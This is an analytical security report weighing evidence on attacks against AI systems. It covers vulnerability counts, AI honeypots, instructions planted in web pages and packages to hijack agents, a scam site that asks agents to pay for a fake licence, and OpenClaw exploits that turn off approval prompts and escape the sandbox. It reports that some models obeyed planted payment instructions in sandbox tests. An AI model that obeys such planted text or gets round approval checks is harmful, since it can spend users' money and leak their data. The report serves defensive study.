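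Prompt injection is absent from the table, but criminals could still be using it regularly to steal data through assistants. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A jailbreak usually has no CVE. A prompt injection against a hosted assistant may leave no evidence outside the provider's logs, and often has no complete remedy.

n8n ranks first in both OWASP's and Expel's advisory counts but has one entry in the table. LiteLLM has three entries, although Expel tracks only about 35 to 40 CVEs for it. These numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they don't suggest that attackers most often exploit the products with the most disclosures.

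Disclosure can also contribute to exploitation. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw within days of it becoming public. A precise published description shows attackers how to exploit a flaw, so they may favour the kinds of flaw that the CVE system describes well.

Expel found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs, or about 53, and calls these "confirmed exploited". Its definition of evidence is too broad to support that label, because it includes demonstration code and changes in EPSS, a statistical score that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. For one of the three Claude flaws it lists, the only indicator shown is a demonstration on GitHub. Nine of the ten products in Expel's table have exactly three CVEs with exploit evidence, and Expel then discusses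 a "top three" for each product, so it is unclear whether it counted all the cases or just picked three. EPSS can also be a poor guide for hosted services. EchoLeak's score in GCVE's record is 7%, higher than about 94% of CVEs, although Microsoft fixed the flaw before publishing it.

Attackers may have used fewer than 4.2% of these CVEs, because demonstrations aren't attacks, or more, because some attacks go unnoticed.

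### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. Some of the disclosures above came through bounties. GitLab's prompt injection record links to a report on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. One of the Ollama flaws that Expel lists could crash the tool, which runs models on a user's own computer. The record for that flaw links to huntr, a bounty platform for AI software.

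Each programme has a scope, which lists the products and types of flaw that qualify for payment. Scope and payment strongly influence what hunters find. Suppose a company pays $5,000 for a prompt injection that exposes another customer's data, and nothing for a jailbreak. A hunter who could find either in a week will look for the injection, and the company's records for that year will contain data leaks and no jailbreaks. If the company then starts paying for jailbreaks, reports of them could rise from zero to hundreds without any change in the model or in what criminals do.

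Programmes also usually pay only for what their staff can reproduce. This is fair to the company but can exclude attacks that matter. An injection that works one time in twenty may fail when staff test it, but a criminal who sends it to 1,000 similar assistants can expect about 50 successes.

A rise in valid reports has similar problems. "Valid" means that the company accepted the report under its own rules. If 20 products receive 40 valid reports one year and 60 products receive 120 the next, reports have tripled but the number per product hasn't changed. More hunters, higher payments or better search tools could also produce a rise. The extra reports show that more flaws of that kind existed than anyone had reported before, and they give the companies a chance to fix them. They don't show that attacks have increased, since the people who found the flaws were working for the reward.

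Bounty programmes could publish more useful numbers than the total, such as how many people reported each flaw. Most pay only the first person to report a flaw and treat later reports as a nuisance. But if ten hunters find the same flaw independently, criminals can probably find it too, so the number of duplicates is some evidence of how easy an attack is. That evidence is weaker now that many hunters may be running the same AI tool on the same code. It would also help to know how many people searched a product and found nothing, but almost no vulnerability records include this.

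### Categories that disclosures support

Disclosures most strongly support categories for weaknesses in the software around a model, such as missing login checks, unsafe handling of a model's output and unprotected tools. These flaws can be tied to specific software versions and fixes, and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities shows that attackers use some of them. Supply chain attacks are also visible, because people can name and remove a compromised package. For example, the malicious code in Trivy, a security scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM, has its own CVE.

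EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitLab flaw are good evidence that prompt injection can work against widely used products and expose private data. They don't show how often anyone tries it. Similarly, for excessive agency, a flaw like Amazon's shows that an agent could act without permission, but not that one has done so for an attacker.

The CVE database has very few entries for jailbreaks, model extraction, evasion or attempts to recover training data. If the people who assign CVEs follow NVIDIA's reasoning, that will stay true however common these attacks become, so the lack of entries isn't evidence that the attacks are rare.

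## What a decoy AI server recorded

A honeypot, or decoy server, can show how often people try an attack over the open internet, which vulnerability databases can't. The most detailed results for AI come from *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026). It introduces Ollure, a decoy that imitates Ollama, the tool for running language models on one's own computer. Four copies of Ollure ran for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most visitors only checked which models the server had and whether they worked. Of the rest, some tried to break into the server by well-known methods, and relatively few tried to manipulate a model.

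### A server with no model

By default, Ollama uses a fixed port and requires no password. Anyone who can reach it can list its models, send prompts, and add or delete models. Ollure accepts the same requests but has no model behind it.

Elzer and colleagues ran a simple and a more responsive version of the decoy, each in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and on a university network. The simple version had a fixed list of models and gave every prompt the same reply. The responsive version kept track of what each visitor had done, so a model that someone had "downloaded" could appear in their list. It also had stored answers to common prompts and used rules to repeat a word on request and work out simple sums. Both versions delayed their answers to imitate the time a real model needs. A simulated download of a model with eight billion parameters took 512 seconds.

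*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) also describes a decoy with no real model behind it, which imitates 14 AI services. A real model would cost money to run, give answers that are hard to reproduce, and offer attackers something to abuse. However, anyone can find out that no model is there by asking a question with a checkable answer.

Ollure's visitors asked such questions, including 1,536 prompts to reverse a string of random letters. The paper describes no rule for doing that. Real models also get this task wrong, so a wrong answer wouldn't have proved that the server was a decoy, but a visitor who wanted a working model could well have left at this point. The study therefore probably recorded first contact much better than whatever abuse would have followed.

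### What visitors asked for

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get information about the service or its models | 230,841 | 79.36% |
| Send a prompt or other text to a model | 56,063 | 19.27% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.37% |

These totals depend heavily on a few very active addresses. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of all the requests that the four decoys recorded. The simple decoys received more than twice as many requests as the responsive ones, but from about the same number of addresses (1,799 against 1,859).

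Many visitors were looking specifically for AI servers. A scanner not built to look for Ollama would normally request the server's front page, which 1,072 addresses did. Almost as many, 979, requested Ollama's list of models.

Most of the prompts were trivial. More than half were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, and many others said "hi" or asked the model to repeat a number. Elzer and colleagues think the senders were checking that the server worked or trying to identify the model. They classed only 19 prompts, about one in 3,000, as toxic, including a request for a methamphetamine recipe.

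Of the 3,983 attempts to change models, 3,832 were downloads, which came from 45 addresses. One decoy, the responsive version in Frankfurt, received 3,593 of them. More than half used names that look like tests, including names for models that don't exist. Another 501 were for "abliterated" models, whose makers have altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Elzer and colleagues find the low number of toxic prompts remarkable given this interest. However, the decoy never supplied a working model of this kind, so a visitor with harmful plans had little reason to continue.

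### Attacks on the server and attacks on the model

In the clearest break-in attempts, visitors misused the field for a model's name. Some entered a file path, hoping the server would reveal its passwords or cloud credentials. Others entered a web address to make the server contact it, either to reach an internal service closed to outsiders or to confirm that the trick worked. About 100 requests, or 0.03% of the total, were of these two kinds. A few visitors also put commands into the definition of a new model, in some cases to install a program that mines cryptocurrency.

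An attacker needs to know Ollama to try these attacks, but none of them involves the model. The same mistakes in a photo-sharing program would allow the same attacks.

The attempts to manipulate a model were more varied:

- Twenty-seven requests tried to add a message asking for a Bitcoin donation to a model's instructions.
- Twenty-nine attempts to create a model used the name of an official one.
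- A few requests set up a persona called Drakonchik, which was to recruit students and researchers for a "sovereign AI" project.
- Others asked the model to reveal its instructions or earlier conversations, or offered it tools for reading and writing files.
- One told the model in French to ignore its instructions and supply the link to a well-known prank video.

Replacing a familiar model with an altered copy is the most worrying of these, because people who share the server could use the copy without knowing it. This would be a model-level attack, although the attacker would get in through an administrative function that has no password.

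Elzer and colleagues also count role-playing prompts as prompt injection, which applies the term too broadly. In 172 requests, for instance, visitors told the model to pretend to be a more capable one. On a bare model server, the visitor supplies all the instructions, so there are no others to override, and giving the model a role is a normal use of the software. Such requests may be unauthorised use of someone else's computer, which is a different offence from prompt injection.

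The paper's example of a campaign that combined many attacks looks like the work of an automated vulnerability scanner. A visitor from a Russian internet provider tried one flaw after another and put CVE numbers in the names of its models, though some of those numbers don't exist or don't match the flaw being tried. The names also contain what appear to be timestamps, which span only eight seconds. One model's template contained an instruction to send user data to an address at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, so nobody could have collected the data there. The scanner's owner may still have planned to attack any server that failed the tests.

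### Fourteen of ATLAS's sixteen tactics

Elzer and colleagues matched the requests they recorded to the tactics in MITRE ATLAS, which are the attacker's goals. They found matches for 14 of the 16 tactics, all except privilege escalation and lateral movement (moving on to other systems). One matching request was enough to count a tactic, so the mapping is weak evidence that attackers use nearly the whole framework.

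The same behaviour can also appear under several headings. Using the open server without a password is listed under both Initial Access and AI Model Access. The attempt to install a cryptocurrency miner is listed under Execution, and also under Command and Control because the miner would have contacted a mining pool. The miner never ran, so no command and control took place. The table's Exfiltration entry describes only the "possibility" of taking data out.

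Most of the tactics, such as Execution and Persistence, come from ATT&CK and apply to any computer. AI Model Access is specific to AI, but even asking an open server to multiply seven by eight could count as this tactic.

The paper also reports attempts to exploit nine of the ten categories in OWASP's LLM list, all except vector and embedding weaknesses. The nine must therefore include misinformation and excessive agency, but a decoy that returns prepared text can't act on its own or mislead anyone with a model's mistakes. The count shows at most that some requests were relevant to these two categories.

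Ollure is good evidence that people systematically search for open AI servers and that a small number try to exploit them. It is weak evidence of attacks on models, because most of the traffic would count as ordinary scanning on any other kind of server.

### What other decoys recorded

Elzer and colleagues also describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón that imitated five AI services at one site. The daily averages for the three academic projects are fairly close:

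| Honeypot | Requests | Addresses | Requests per site per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ollure (four sites, 84 days) | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| HIVE-AI (one site, 20 days) | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |
| InferD (one site, eight weeks) | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |

The match between Ollure and HIVE-AI is partly luck, since Ollure's own decoys received anywhere from 244 to 1,859 requests a day. HIVE-AI also had a different purpose. Its designers used language models to analyse the captured requests, and mainly wanted to protect those models from instructions hidden in the requests. According to Elzer and colleagues, HIVE-AI's designers left a detailed account of the attacks to others.

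InferD recorded a more serious attack. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that would search a server for passwords and keys, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests misused a LiteLLM feature that tests a connection to an MCP server by starting whatever program the request names. The program would have returned the stolen keys disguised as a tool's description, so a company watching for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The attackers knew the software well and wanted AI credentials, but they didn't need to fool a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini say that one server over eight weeks can't support claims about attackers in general.

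*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, reports that attackers misused the same feature, this time to install a cryptocurrency miner. The flaw is one of the LiteLLM entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

Wiz also claims to have seen "blind prompt injection", in which a prompt gets an agent to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. Some sessions ended with a working miner. If Wiz is right, prompt injection compromised a system, though a decoy one. But Wiz doesn't have the prompts, and instead published a reconstruction based on the commands that ran and on known injection methods. The decoys ran software such as Langflow's rival Flowise. An ordinary flaw in a tool like that could also let an outsider run commands, so the claim isn't convincing without the prompts.

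Decoys for MCP servers suggest that attackers' interest grew quickly. In late 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported that visitors found its MCP decoys within days but tried no MCP-specific attacks. By the second week of January 2026, it was recording attempts to run commands through MCP servers, according to OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report*. A different decoy attracted about 1,000 sources between May and July 2026. Of these, 596 used the protocol and 24 went on to exploit the server, according to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*. Attackers also used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models. The decoys differ too much to give a growth rate, but GreyNoise's finding of no MCP-specific attacks is clearly out of date.

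### Researchers, criminals and shared addresses

A request for a list of models looks the same whether an attacker or a researcher sends it. Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that services such as Shodan and Censys constantly scan the internet for legitimate purposes, and Hammouchi and Lenzini found that such services made up a substantial share of their sources.

Two honeypot operators can also describe the same behaviour differently. GreyNoise recorded a campaign that made Ollama servers contact outside addresses, and judged that the people behind it were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters. Elzer and colleagues saw requests using the same kind of callback address and listed them as attacks.

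GreyNoise counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these sessions in eleven days, and the most common prompt was "hi". GreyNoise attributes those sessions to a professional criminal because both addresses had been used to try to exploit more than 200 other flaws. That history is a decent reason for suspicion, but hosting companies rent the same address to different customers over time, so the earlier attempts may have come from someone else.

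Zenity Labs, the research arm of the agent-security company Zenity, makes a weaker case. Its decoys received about 60,000 simple test requests from 235 addresses between February and June 2026. It admits that researchers use the same techniques. It still infers a malicious campaign from the volume of requests and "the absence of verified intent", even though not knowing why someone scanned a server isn't evidence of malice.

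The number of addresses doesn't show how many people are involved. In Ollure, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. These could be separate visitors with narrow interests, or a few operators spreading their work over many addresses. GreyNoise's callback campaign used 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool and possibly a single team.

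There is some evidence of what the criminals who probe AI servers want. Techzine reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions linked to a group that finds open AI servers, tests them and resells access. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes several groups that ran their own AI workloads on exposed servers for free. Such groups have good reason to ask a server which models it has and whether they work before using it or selling access to it.

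### Why counts of exposed servers differ

The number of attempts per decoy would be more useful alongside the number of real servers exposed to the same visitors. Published figures for exposed Ollama servers range from about 16,000 to 175,000, mostly because they measure different things.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers every day for a year. They found 16,059 addresses on the last day, in February 2026, and 152,137 over the whole year. The yearly total includes every address that answered at least once, and 26.4% of those appeared on only one day.

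The two are connected by how long an address stays visible:

total addresses = average daily count × days observed / average days each address appears

With Xu and colleagues' figures, that is 13,254 × 362 / 31.5, or about 152,000. If every address had stayed online all year, the total would have equalled the daily count. The total also isn't a count of separate servers, because a server that restarts with a new address is counted twice.

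The choice greatly affects any estimate of risk. Suppose attackers broke into 1,000 Ollama servers in a year. Dividing by the cumulative total gives a risk of 0.7%. But only about 13,000 servers were open at any one time, so the risk to a server left open all year would be closer to 7.5%.

Xu and colleagues cite an industry count of more than 175,000 exposed Ollama servers. That is over ten times the most they saw on any single day (16,821), so it is probably a cumulative total. Other counts cover more software, such as the 320,102 AI services of 15 types in a study cited by Hammouchi and Lenzini. Counts for a single day also depend on whether they measure services or addresses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 but only 8,758 addresses, because one address can host several services. Scans may also include a few honeypots, since a good decoy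 responds exactly as a real server would.

### Attacks that never reach a decoy

Ollure recorded no indirect prompt injection, and it had almost no chance of doing so because it didn't read web pages or emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. It had no training data to poison and no customer application with a hidden prompt to steal. Visitors offered it tools, but it had no agent that could misuse them and no company data that an agent could leak.

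Ollure is also unlikely to record attackers who target specific victims. Someone who wants a particular bank's data will study that bank's systems, not an unadvertised server in Frankfurt. A company whose chatbot uses a commercial model through an API may have no Ollama server, in which case nearly everything Ollure recorded is irrelevant to it.

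## Instructions planted for AI agents in web pages and packages

Outsiders can search for indirect prompt injection because the attacker has to put the text where an agent will read it. Searches of public web pages and software registries have found plenty of planted text. Most of it consists of jokes, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI crawlers away, but some contains instructions for agents to send money or reveal secrets. None of the searches found an agent in use obeying such an instruction or documented a victim.

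### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive includes blogs, forums and their comments, but leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

The search had three steps:

1. A program looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
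2. Gemini, Google's language model, judged the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People checked the results.

The last two steps were needed because most of the pages with these phrases were articles about prompt injection. The first step would have missed an attacker who avoided the well-known phrases, and Google acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording.

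Google found few attempts to steal data, and the one it describes was a website author's experiment. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. However, it reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### A percentage without a total

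Google doesn't give the number of malicious cases in either month. If the count rose from 25 to 33, chance could easily explain the difference. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much too large to be chance if the cases were independent, but they often aren't, since one site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages. The archive also varies in size. If it grew from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages, a raw count would rise by 32% even if malicious text were no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

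It's also unclear what the category covers. Google's post uses the word "malicious" only for data theft and destruction, while Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) also applies it to search manipulation and attempts to block agents.

An independent study provides the missing kind of figure, though not for the same months. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless text, such as tutorials. The remaining 12,075 were injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. They came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

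Host counts are often more informative than page counts. One template, a command for the model to ignore its instructions and tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. If Google counted pages, a single site owner could have caused much of the 32% rise by adding a line to every page.

Khodayari and colleagues also found 3,312 injections through the scanning services Censys and Shodan. In the combined data, only 13 injections were attempts to steal data and 157 contained destructive commands. If Google's malicious category also totaled 170 injections, a 32% rise would mean about 54 more on the whole public web.

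### What the planted text asks for

The security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* gives the site, the hiding place and a suggested motive for each. The table sorts the findings by purpose. An injection can have several purposes, so the counts in the last column overlap.

| Purpose | Google | Sewani | Khodayari and colleagues |
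| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prank or nuisance | Hidden text that changes an assistant's tone | A hidden note, labelled "AI funnies", that asks for a refusal | 8,469 requests for random or useless output |
| Search manipulation and promotion | Text that promotes one business over others | A redirect to the site's own address; a request to credit a blogger | 1,521 |
| Data theft | A few, with little sophistication | A request for an API key | 13 |
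| Fraud | No example | A $5,000 PayPal payment; a donation link | No separate category |
| Destruction | A command to delete all files | A command to delete a directory | 157 |
| Keeping AI away | A page that never finishes loading | A false copyright ban, with a poem about corn as the fallback | 4,093 |

Two of Forcepoint's ten examples don't fit the table. One sends agents to a site's administration page, and the other looks like a test message that several sites have copied.

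The purpose of these instructions is hard to judge from the text alone, and Sewani tends to choose the more alarming reading. The request for an API key includes an instruction not to "spit out the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is a hidden string that contestants try to find, so the author may have wanted to stop people from solving a puzzle with AI. Sewani reads the same words as an attempt to hide the injection. He also thinks the "AI funnies" label is meant to make the text look harmless to anyone who inspects the page, but the label may be accurate. The $5,000 request looks more like fraud because it gives an amount, a link and the buttons to press, though the page doesn't show whether the person who wrote it expected an agent to pay.

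Sewani also argues that shared wording across sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues confirm that wording is reused, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections they found. But "ignore all previous instructions" is a famous phrase that anyone can copy. Help Net Security also reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Many of the people who plant this text are hardly attackers in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, while comments and other posts by users accounted for under 2%. A photographer who tells a scraper to output nonsense, for example, is trying to control how their work is used. The text is still technically prompt injection, and a company whose agent reads it may get a useless answer. But a count that includes such cases is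 weak evidence of how many criminals use the method.

### Websites that ask agents to pay

The best evidence of criminal intent comes from the security company Zscaler. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that it found by July 2026. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a Python software library. The scheme was meant to work as follows:

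1. A programmer asks an agent to fix a problem with the library, and the agent searches the web.
2. The site appears high in the results because its owner has filled it with relevant keywords.
3. Hidden text and the site's machine-readable description tell the agent that it needs a developer licence to clear an error.
4. The agent pays $3 by card or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency.
5. In the cryptocurrency version, the site then displays a fake licence key.

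Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each pointing to a similar site. According to SC Media, other sites carried requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. These sites and repositories are much stronger evidence of an organised attempt than a line of text on a blog.

The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but this isn't evidence that an agent paid. The amounts were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier schemes. Even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't have shown that an agent made it, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

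Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tried it with 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money at risk. Four of the models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls its test results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what happened in a sandbox. The experiment shows the trap can work on some models if nothing else stops the payment. A company that requires a person to approve every purchase might lose nothing, even if its agent uses one of those four models.

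The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text instructed models to rank the fake site first in answers about DeBank. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. This is search manipulation, probably intended to enable fraud, since someone who trusts a fake financial site may connect their account to it.

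The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler documents none. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, and it seems to present attempts as actual harm. Anyone who counts losses using this database would include a case with no known victim.

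### Injection tools for sale

*Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that criminals are selling programs that write indirect prompt injections. The programs, which cost from around $150 a month, generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. The calendar invitations may be the most worrying, because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then read the attacker's instructions without the user opening anything.

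Proofpoint shows the tools' output but not an attack on a customer. It doubts that an agent would even process the hidden text in one of the PDFs. A seller can earn $150 a month from a tool that rarely works if buyers believe it works. Proofpoint says most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, and it suspects criminals have little reason to switch to it while deceiving people works so well.

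Proofpoint does cite one earlier attempt, from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, in which scammers hid instructions in a scam page to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. Here the target and motive are clear, but Proofpoint doesn't say whether the attempt worked.

Two August reports, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and one by Cybersecurity Dive, repeat Proofpoint's findings and shouldn't count as further sightings. The security company Bitsight has separate evidence of criminals' interest. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose by 67% between February and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). This figure combines three topics, so mentions of prompt injection may have risen by much more or much less. Forum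 mentions are also a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, probably in part because of takedowns and moves to private channels.

### Packages and MCP servers

Attackers can also hide instructions in the description an agent reads to learn what a tool does, a technique called tool poisoning. OX Security, which sells software security, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 for its *Plug and Pray* report, published in November. The components came from npm and PyPI (the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages), MCP servers, and agent skills (packages of instructions that teach an agent a task).

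Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX had flagged as suspicious. The magazine doesn't give the number flagged, so a company can't use this figure to estimate how likely a server it installs is to contain planted instructions. If OX had examined 10,000 servers and flagged 100, the 22 with such instructions would be 0.22% of all the servers examined. If it had flagged 2,000, the share would be 4.4%.

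For agent skills, the share was 26%, again of those flagged. The security company Snyk confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of the 3,984 skills it scanned on one marketplace, or 1.9%. The two companies used different samples and definitions, but a reader who mistook OX's figure for a share of all skills would think the problem was nearly 14 times as common as Snyk found.

OX also says that 16% of flagged MCP servers ran code when someone installed or imported them, and concludes that planted instructions have become more common than malicious code in some ecosystems. But OX may have missed more malicious code than planted instructions. About two-thirds of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where OX couldn't verify the code, while any agent that connects can see a tool's description.

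The company has a commercial reason to stress the new threat, and its chief executive used the report to call for "a new model for software trust". He may be right, but attackers still use ordinary malware. Help Net Security describes a campaign called FakeGit, in which about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories spread conventional malware called SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as agent skills or MCP servers to lure victims.

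### From planted text to harm

An indirect injection does harm only if someone plants the text, an agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and the resulting action causes someone a loss. The studies observed some of these steps far more often than others.

| Source | Text planted | Read by an agent in use | Obeyed | Harm to a victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes | No | No | No |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Yes | No | In a lab, in up to 8% of trials | No |
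| Sewani | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zscaler | Yes | No | In a sandbox, by 4 of 26 models | No |
| Proofpoint | Tools for sale | No | No | No |
| OX, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Yes, in packages | No | No | No |

A "no" means that the source doesn't document the event. AI crawlers have very likely read many of these pages. But Sewani overstates his evidence when he concludes that in every one of his cases "a real-world action executes". He shows that the text appeared on ten pages, but doesn't show any agent acting on it.

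The laboratory results measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which let a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article. Zscaler's four in 26 is a share of models, not of attempts, and it comes from a single scam.

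Forcepoint has also tested whether AI obeys planted instructions. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney used one email summariser with no safeguards, so the result is close to a worst case. Researchers went further with EchoLeak, using it to get data out of a widely used product, but this was not a criminal attack.

Low obedience doesn't make the attack pointless. Take an invented page that asks for $5,000 and gets 1,000 visits from agents in a month. If 2% of those agents can make payments and 1% of that group obey, the expected number of payments is:

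1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2

That is one payment every five months, or an average of $1,000 a month, for text that costs almost nothing to write. If one visiting agent in 10,000 could pay, the average would drop to $5 a month. Web scans can't be used to distinguish these cases because they count pages, not visits, permissions or payments.

The evidence is enough to conclude that people plant instructions for AI agents on the live web, and that some of them are trying to commit fraud. MITRE labels indirect prompt injection "demonstrated", but Zscaler's payment scam seems to qualify it as "realized", which, read literally, covers failed attempts. Before changing the label, MITRE could reasonably want proof that an agent in use read the planted text. The studies can't be used to estimate how often these instructions compromise agents or cause losses.

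Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Khodayari and colleagues found 18 hosts with honeypot instructions, which tell an agent to do something the site's owner can detect, such as contacting a particular address. Researchers could put harmless instructions like these on ordinary pages and measure what share of visiting agents respond. Google could do more, because it runs AI systems that read the web. It could publish how often those systems encounter planted instructions, how often they follow them, and how often another safeguard stops the action.

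## New attacks on agents and how soon the frameworks list them

Planted web pages became a threat only once people gave language models browsers and payment tools, and each new kind of agent brings further attacks. A framework is most useful to a company that runs agents if it lists an attack before criminals start using it, or at least soon afterwards. MITRE and OWASP have sometimes done this, but at other times they have taken a year or more. The listing dates can mislead, though, because a new attack can fit under a broad category that gives defenders little idea of how the attack works.

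### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can clear an inbox, send emails and check its user in for a flight. It appeared in late 2025 as Clawdbot, then became MoltBot and then OpenClaw in the last days of January 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing CNBC, reports that it went from a niche project to more than 145,000 stars on GitHub in under two weeks. People can star a project without using it, but the same report says that over 100,000 people had given the agent access to their systems.

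Researchers began publishing attacks on it almost at once. MITRE (2026) released an investigation on 9 February, six days after the latest of its four case studies.

| Date | Attack | Carried out by | How far it went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 January | Exposed control panels | Jamieson O'Reilly, a researcher | He read users' credentials and sent prompts to their agents |
| 26 January | Poisoned skill | A researcher | The skill contacted his server and warned the user |
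| 1 February | One-click takeover | Researchers at DepthFirst | They showed that a link could take over the computer, and reported the flaw |
| 3 February | Control through a web page | Researchers at HiddenLayer | They made the agent wait for commands from their server |

None of the four cases involved a real adversary, although MITRE's introduction refers to "critical incidents". The ATLAS records, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, label the panels, the one-click takeover and the web page as exercises, and describe the skill as a proof of concept.

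The exposed panels come closest to a real incident because they belonged to ordinary users. In PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, O'Reilly searched the internet for the control page's title and found hundreds of panels. Some displayed keys for Anthropic, Telegram and Slack in plain text. Anyone could have run the same search. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) publicised the problem two days later. Neither account identifies a criminal who exploited it.

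The poisoned skill was titled "What Would Elon Do?", and MITRE reports that it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. According to PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, the researcher used a script to inflate that number, so it isn't a count of victims. Some people did install the skill, but it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running the hidden command. The skill's connection with OpenClaw was the registry where the researcher published it.

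The one-click takeover didn't require anyone to fool a model. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* gives roughly these steps:

1. The victim clicks a link, and a script on the page opens the victim's OpenClaw control panel with a setting that points to the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw trusts the setting and sends its access token to that server.
3. The script uses the token to turn off the requests for the user's approval.
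4. It moves the agent out of its sandbox, so that commands run directly on the computer.

A web application with no AI in it could have the same flaw.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, fooled OpenClaw's model with instructions hidden in a web page. The instructions imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control the model, and the model then ran a script. In HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, the script writes further instructions into a file called HEARTBEAT.md, and the agent silently waits for orders from the attacker's server.

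### A real campaign that MITRE left out

Criminals were attacking OpenClaw's users in the same weeks. BeyondMachines' *ClawdBot AI Ecosystem Hit by Massive Supply Chain Attack Distributing NovaStealer* reports 386 malicious skills on GitHub and ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. It advises anyone who finds traces of the malware to assume their credentials and cryptocurrency keys are compromised. The unofficial wiki page *ClawHavoc* says the security firm Koi named the campaign on 1 February, eight days before MITRE published its investigation.

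Unit 42 found malicious skills that would not work until the agent or its user had completed a "prerequisite", which directed them to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into a terminal. Attackers have long persuaded people to paste commands they don't understand, and the same trick may work on agents.

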